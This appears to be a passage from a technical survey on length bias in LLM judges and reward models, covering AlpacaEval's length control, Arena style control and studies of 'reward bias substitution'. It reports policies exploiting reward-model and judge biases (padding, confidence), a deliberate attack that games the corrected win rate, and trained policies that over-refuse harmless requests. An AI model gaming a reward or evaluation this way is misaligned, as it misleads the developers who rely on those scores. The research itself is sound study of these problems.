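$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(y_m) - \text{len}(y_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

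Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ is the baseline, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across instructions. The first term is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, $\phi_{m,b}$ describes how strongly length affects the judge's preference between these two models. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, an answer already much longer than the baseline's gains little from added length. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ describes how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

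The researchers first estimate $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other terms for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

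Leaving length out of the regression from the start would not have the same effect, because the model term would then absorb the judge's preference for length.

In an invented example, a model answers four instructions and writes 200 characters more than the baseline on two of them and 600 more on the other two. The standard deviation $s$ of these differences is 200. Let $\phi_{m,b}$ be 0.8, and let the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 or −1.0.

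| Instruction | Extra characters | Model and instruction terms | Length term | Predicted win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −0.2 | 0.61 | 60% | 45% |
| B | 200 | −1.0 | 0.61 | 40% | 27% |
| C | 600 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 64% | 45% |
| D | 600 | −1.0 | 0.80 | 45% | 27% |
| Average | | | | 52% | 36% |

The model seems slightly better than the baseline before the correction but is clearly worse after it. The 36% is an extrapolation, since the model never wrote an answer as short as the baseline's. ODIN's Pareto front avoids this extrapolation by comparing policies whose answers have similar average lengths.

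On the March 2024 leaderboard, length control lowered the win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with the baseline's 2,049. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged only 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Most of the leading models gained from the correction because the baseline is wordy. According to Dubois and colleagues, the models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through RLHF, which would fit the suspicion that they had exploited the judge's length bias.

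### The same model, brief and wordy

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while giving all necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. If verbosity doesn't affect the measure, a model's win rate should barely change between the two instructions. The table gives the win rates for concise and verbose answers.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
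|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, but much less well for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by being verbose instead of concise, compared with 15 before, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across concise, ordinary and verbose answers, relative to the win rate, fell from about 25% to 10%. It fell partly because the corrected win rates are higher. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a concise answer can omit something useful.

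"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also ranked 38 models by raw win rate and by length-controlled win rate, then compared both rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07, the improvement could be luck. If the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than human voters did, because the Arena ranking had no length adjustment at the time.

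### Ways around the correction

The regression estimates $\phi_{m,b}$ from how the judge's preference varies with the length difference across instructions. If a model pads every answer by nearly the same amount, the standard deviation $s$ is small and $\tanh$ is close to 1 for every instruction. The length term is then nearly constant, and its effect looks the same as that of a stronger model, so the correction could miss this padding. The correction also can't adapt to the question, because the formula has one length coefficient for all instructions.

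Dubois and colleagues tested a more deliberate attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lose and the answers of similar length win, the regression predicts that the model would do well if it wrote more. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. A weak penalty on the size of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models that weren't gaming the metric. The attack still gains 8.5 points, though anyone who also looks at the raw win rate would notice it.

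A simpler correction resembles ChatGLM's balancing. It splits the instructions into those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the win rates of the two groups. This length-balanced win rate correlated 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but the same attack raised it by 40.8 points. One group can contain just a few hand-picked answers and still count for half of the result.

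### Stating the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) showed that one can change the length-controlled win rate without any such attack. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to obey word limits, then varied the limits in the prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That range is about as wide as SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the tests by Meng and colleagues, so a developer could gain as much by picking a favourable length as by picking a better training method.

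A very tight limit may make a model's answers worse by forcing it to leave things out. The experiment doesn't show how much of the six points is a real difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues claimed only to reduce the effect of verbosity.

Yuan and colleagues think the problem lies in the prompts. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. If the prompt doesn't specify a length, a judge has no correct length to apply. They add a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit for each instruction is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer becomes the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, an LLM judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit.

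The last column of the table divides each win rate by the share of answers within the length limit, to show how well a model did when its answers stayed within that limit.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

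Llama 3 70B came first because it usually kept to the limit, even though it did worst on the answers that were within the limit. The last column is only a rough guide, because each model kept to the limit on different prompts. The benchmark prevents models from winning by writing more, but its win rate mixes the quality of an answer with the ability to keep to a length limit. It also doesn't show how long an answer should be when the user hasn't set a limit.

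Models can learn to obey word limits. Yuan and colleagues added limits to existing preference pairs and reversed the preference label when the original winner exceeded the limit. After DPO on the original and modified pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model exceeded the limit on 7.1% of prompts, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO.

### Information and length

A more basic objection is that judges may prefer long answers for their content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the quality a judge perceives in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper measures by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

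The experiments varied either desirability or information mass while trying to hold the other constant. Pasting three copies of each GPT-4 answer together tripled its length without adding information, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred the originals. It also marked down answers full of broad, unrelated details. When the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning desirability, the win rate rose with information mass. The paper concludes that length influences judges mainly through the information that comes with it.

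This is probably part of the explanation. But entropy doesn't measure whether the reader needs the information. It also rose with word count in the paper's data, so the two remain hard to separate. The three judges in *Judging the Judges* favoured elaboration even when it added no facts.

In the same paper, people also compared GPT-4's answers with those of the AlpacaEval baseline. The table gives the win rates as judged by people and by GPT-4, before and after length control.

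| Style GPT-4 was told to use | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the raw win rate was closer to people's choices than the length-controlled one. The judge also didn't seem to favor length more than people did, since it was most generous to the concise answers.

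This doesn't necessarily contradict the better agreement with Chatbot Arena. That comparison involved different models, some of which may have learned to pad their answers. Here a single model wrote longer or shorter answers on request, and its concise answers probably lacked things that people wanted. The corrected rate of 35.2% is a guess at how the concise GPT-4 would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy the concise version.

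The paper proposes matching lengths in advance instead. In its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 writes a reference answer in each of five length ranges, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range. People and the judge then differed by only about one point on average. Both used the new references, so this shows that they agree when lengths match, but not that the references are fair. An 800-word reference answer to a simple question is likely to contain padding, and the paper acknowledges that changing an answer's length may change its quality.

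AdapAlpaca gives a useful estimate of how much DPO gains from length. DPO lengthened the answers of three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chat model, by 39% to 45%. It raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the length-matched win rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the answers being compared were similar in length.

### A target for training

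Researchers now often use the length-controlled win rate as their main result, including in several of the papers on length penalties and calibration. In *RAINBOW PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) combined parts of several DPO variants and raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. They chose components and settings partly by their results on AlpacaEval 2, so the final figure may be somewhat inflated.

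Their results also show why it helps to report both rates. When they changed DPO to average over tokens, the raw win rate hardly moved, from 42.29% to 42.37%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 41.88% to 44.27%. The average answer length fell from 2,169 to 1,942. The new answers won about as often as the old ones and were about 10% shorter. That has some value, but a reader who saw only the length-controlled rate might assume that the content had improved.

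### Style control on public leaderboards

Human votes have the same problem. Chatbot Arena rates chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) described how the group behind the site had added style control, which extends that model with terms for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. Length enters as a relative difference:

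$$\frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A + \text{len}_B}$$

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. After rescaling, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the other coefficients exceeded 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would therefore win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one has a single length coefficient for all chatbots, so differences between wordy and concise chatbots can also affect the estimate.

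With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational. If a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step, the answer may become both longer and better, and the chatbot's style-controlled rating can then be too low.

Other evaluations adopted the idea. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied it to Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge replaces the voters, and again found that length was the most influential style feature. *SciArena* (2025) used it for questions about scientific literature. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, added a separate control for the number of named entities in an answer, as a crude way to distinguish specific information from length.

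*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the style-controlled ranking has been the default on Arena.ai, Chatbot Arena's successor, since May 2025. The paper uses the same method to rate chatbots that ten AI agents each trained from the same base model. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. In a later set of 65 direct comparisons, voters preferred NVIDIA's own version of the model 39 times and the version trained by GPT-6 Astra 18 times. Yet the two had almost the same style-controlled rating, 1,061 and 1,054. In the regression behind these ratings, length and formatting account for nearly all of the voters' preference for NVIDIA's version.

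The study also shows that the attribution can be unstable. In the first round, the length coefficient was 0.169, with a margin of error that included zero, and lists had a larger coefficient. In the second round, the length coefficient was 0.394. Style control also doesn't stop a chatbot from gaining by writing more. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Answers of 61 tokens may simply have been too short.

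The French government's leaderboard, Compar:IA, also has style control on by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 Compar:IA votes and found that extra length helped much more when answers were short than when they were already long, which supports the levelling-off in AlpacaEval's formula. But long answers also tended to have more bold text and lists, so the regression couldn't cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting.

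Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with tests of capability that don't rely on votes. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the raw ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.64 after adding length and language features. Formatting control lowered the correlation slightly on all seven tests, though every difference was small enough to be chance. They conclude that the adjustment changes what a ranking measures, with no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better, and recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

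## Does removing length bias create other faults?

Removing length bias can create other faults, though the direct evidence for chatbots comes mainly from one experiment. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a length penalty, and it became overconfident and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. They call this kind of failure reward bias substitution, in which developers remove one bias from a reward and the policy exploits another without any gain in true quality.

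### Biases that offset each other

Suppose a user asks when a little-known treaty was signed, and the policy's best guess is unreliable. One answer states the guessed year as fact. Another gives the same year but adds that it may be wrong, which takes 30 more tokens. The reward model deducts 0.3 for expressing doubt and adds 0.01 per token because of its length bias (these numbers are invented). The two biases cancel, so both answers get the same reward.

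If developers remove only the length bonus, the confident answer leads by 0.3 in reward. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, that lead multiplies its odds in the ideal policy by about 4.5. The policy will state more of its guesses as facts, although nobody changed the reward for confidence.

Some evidence supports each part of this example. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which reward models scored identical answers higher when the stated confidence was higher, and other work in which language models wrote more when they were uncertain. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

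Flattery may also be linked to length, but the direction is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that an LLM judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery. But the models' verdicts on the same posts, collected with separate prompts, showed no reliable link with length. In the audit of Gemini models mentioned earlier, sycophancy scores rose slightly with length.

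Lamparth and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, in which training an image classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

### Fixed answers and the policy's own answers

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in a benchmark, but the policy's own answers may combine length, confidence and quality differently. In the treaty example, the benchmark's confident and hedged answers might be equally long. Developers would then confirm that the length bonus was gone but miss the coming change in confidence.

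Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any bias other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
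| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, as when a length penalty favours incomplete instructions for changing a tyre. A weaker correction would help only in the first case, so developers can distinguish the two causes by trying a range of weaker corrections and checking whether any of them improves quality.

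The first theorem is that no score computed only on the fixed answers can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if developers know the true quality of each answer. The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and fixed answers, and differ only in the SFT model.

A slightly adapted version shows how this works. The reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality has real value. The three are unrelated among the fixed answers, and the correction removes the length term exactly. If the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution, the correction changes the policy's average confidence or quality by

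$$-\frac{\text{correlation with length in the SFT model's answers}}{\beta}$$

The length bonus had been pulling up whatever went with length, and removing it undoes that pull. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
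| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the correlation between length and the second bias is +0.5 instead of −0.5, so removing the length bonus reduces the second bias. The argument works with either sign, but in the published version it is easier to see that the definitions oddly count any change in another bias, even a decrease. A policy that became less overconfident and slightly worse would count as harmful substitution, even though it wasn't exploiting confidence.

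The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. It applies only when the fixed answers differ from what the SFT model writes. If developers check a correction on the SFT model's own answers and know $\beta$, they can reweight those answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate how the trained policy will behave. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the SFT model rarely gives.

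Tests on fixed answers are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues that compared ten reward models' benchmark accuracy with the results of using them for best-of-N selection and PPO, as scored by other reward models. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N results and 0.61 with the PPO results.

The second theorem is that measuring both trained policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use those measurements. In practice, developers would use each reward for best-of-N selection or a short PPO run, then compare the answers' quality, length, confidence and flattery. They would still need a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the biases that matter.

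### A length penalty and overconfidence

For their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the rewards came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the maths test by Fein and colleagues. The team subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

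They then tested the policies on two sets of 1,000 questions. One came from TriviaQA, a collection of open trivia questions, and the policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. The other came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In a third test, a user questioned the policy's answer, and the researchers counted how often the policy abandoned a correct answer.

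| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty, not GRPO itself, caused the later changes. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without a penalty to 65% with the strongest penalty. MMLU accuracy did not change, so the policy had not suffered a general loss of knowledge. The penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user.

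Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at 8 points as harmful substitution. They classify the result at 4 points as intermediate, because the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold for statistical significance.

The drop in TriviaQA accuracy is large, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52% with the strongest penalty and 53% to 58% without one. Each run used 1,000 questions, so the extra width probably comes mostly from differences between the four runs.

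The drop in accuracy also accounts for most of the increase in overconfidence. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Of the extra 19 points, 15 come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A policy that had learned to exploit a reward for confidence would probably show a larger rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. They suggest checking this by comparing answers to the same prompt while controlling for length. They also didn't measure whether the policy refused more questions, though they think this is unlikely.

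It's unclear how much length bias there was to remove. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the within-prompt correlation between the reward model's scores and length was only +0.134 on general prompts. The researchers used preset penalties instead of estimating the bias first. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an 8-point lead means a predicted preference of 99.97%, so 8 points per 100 tokens is a very strong penalty unless the reward model's scores are widely spread. That penalty also made answers shorter than before training. The experiment may therefore be a better test of rewarding brevity than of removing length bias.

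There is independent evidence that this reward model has other exploitable biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a strong LLM judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The audit did not cover stated confidence.

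### LOESS calibration checked within prompts

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied LOESS calibration to all five reward models from the maths test. This correction, proposed by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the usual reward for an answer's length. The experiment tested it on the kind of comparison developers would use it for. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one before and after calibration.

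On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the pooled mean absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the mean absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate of answers selected after calibration against those selected before it.

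| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Maths, before | Maths, after | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 | 51.2% |

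All four newer models ended with a negative correlation on AlpacaEval, although AllenAI's was already negative. All five models ended with a positive correlation on the maths problems.

The likely reason is that LOESS fits one curve to answers from many prompts. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers probably also receive higher rewards, so the curve rises more steeply than the scores within a prompt, and subtracting it penalises long answers too much. Hard maths problems may need longer solutions and receive lower rewards, in which case the curve would slope downwards and subtracting it would give longer answers a bonus.

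Calibration reduced the within-prompt correlation on both sets of prompts for DeBERTa, the reward model with the strongest length bias. Its problems arose mostly where there was little bias to remove.

The effects on quality were mixed. All the win rates were within two points of 50%, but two were significantly below it and two significantly above. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most negative correlation after calibration but also the highest win rate, so the correlation did not predict quality. The clearest loss was in maths, where the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

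The researchers measured only length bias, so these results don't demonstrate bias substitution. They do show that a correction can succeed on answers pooled across prompts but fail on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The re-test also doesn't overturn the improvements that Huang and colleagues reported with DPO, because they used different reward models and trained policies on the calibrated rewards.

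The same test included a correction by Fein and colleagues, which finds the direction in a reward model's last hidden layer that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, then removes it. On AlpacaEval, this moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models and improved the selected answers for four. But for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%, the worst result for either method. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the favourable comparison with LOESS calibration needs an independent check.

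### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. In their view, certifying success requires both an improvement in the trained policy's true quality and measurements of a stated list of other biases. None of the works reported both.

In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them, LOESS calibration and the method by Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the re-test. Another twelve, including ODIN and FiMi-RM, reported better policies but did not measure enough other biases. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality. No work in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

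A method that hasn't been shown to be free of other faults doesn't necessarily have them. One of the twelve methods, by Srivastava and colleagues in 2026, did track refusals of harmless requests, which rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

Some of the five failures are also open to dispute. Park and colleagues found no significant loss when they added a length term to DPO for summaries. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting, which they consider significant. Each result comes from a single training run, so neither reading accounts for variation between runs.

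The survey's 30 works do not include *ChatGLM-RLHF*, but they do include a nearly identical balancing procedure by Singhal and colleagues and a re-test of it by Bu and colleagues. On RLCD, the policy trained with balanced data won 44% of comparisons, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to either overcorrection or harmful substitution. They doubt the correction was simply too strong, because the correlation with length had barely changed. On Stack, the policy won 57%, and they think balancing may have succeeded but can't rule out a side effect.

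These classifications treat the LLM judges' choices as true quality, although the judges may favour longer answers.

### Does the argument apply to balanced data?

Bucket-based length balancing changes the training data and produces a new reward model, while the theorems concern a correction to an existing reward. For DPO, Lamparth and colleagues show that one can still classify the effect of changed data by comparing the policies before and after the change. They expect the limits of fixed-answer tests to apply there too, but don't prove it. We can therefore only infer how far their findings apply to ChatGLM's method.

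Simple arithmetic suggests that balancing and a length penalty are closer than they look. Suppose the longer answer wins a share $s$ of the pairs in a narrow bucket, with $s$ above one half. Balancing by discarding pairs keeps each of its wins with probability $(1-s)/s$ and keeps all its losses. This multiplies the longer answer's odds of winning any given comparison by $(1-s)/s$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a reward model that fits its data perfectly would learn

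$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where the gap is the longer answer's reward minus the shorter one's. This is a length penalty whose size depends on the bucket. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs with a 100-token difference, the penalty is 0.41, or about 0.004 per token. That matches the deduction in the earlier example of complete and incomplete answers.

Balancing could therefore increase overconfidence in the same way as the penalty in the treaty example, by removing the length bonus but leaving the deduction for expressing doubt. The effect may well be milder than in the GRPO experiment, because even a bucket where the longer answer wins 75% of pairs implies a penalty of only 1.1 points. This comparison is rough, since the Skywork reward model's scores may be on a different scale.

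Real reward models don't fit their data perfectly. Without length as an easy cue, a retrained model may learn more about quality, as the Stack result suggests, or it may rely on another cue, such as formatting or a confident tone. A score correction can't teach the model more about quality, because it doesn't change what the model has learned.

In 2026 work described by Lamparth and colleagues, George Wang and colleagues reweighted preference pairs to reduce a reward model's biases. The model's accuracy on one easy group of safety questions fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Giving these pairs less weight had made the model favour refusing harmless requests. Bucket-based length balancing randomly discards pairs in which the longer answer won, so it could remove many such pairs too.

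Zhipu's published results can't settle whether this happened to ChatGLM, because they include no policy trained with an unbalanced reward model.

### Tests in other settings

The GRPO experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the features to measure in advance, so they may have missed other changes in the policies. Their classification uses averages, so it would not detect a policy that became more confident on some questions and less confident on others by the same amount.

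In a 2025 study, Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty during PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training, and the policies became overly cautious and refused too much. The researchers gave examples of these refusals but did not measure whether they were more common than without the penalty.

For *side effects of length penalty in rl*, an informal write-up on the forum LessWrong, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths using GRPO with a length penalty. The models' written reasoning became more faithful in a test that added hints to MMLU questions, although the researchers had been concerned that shorter reasoning might omit information people need to monitor a model. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but none that worried them much. Results from maths training may not carry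 over to open-ended chat, so these findings don't contradict the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found.
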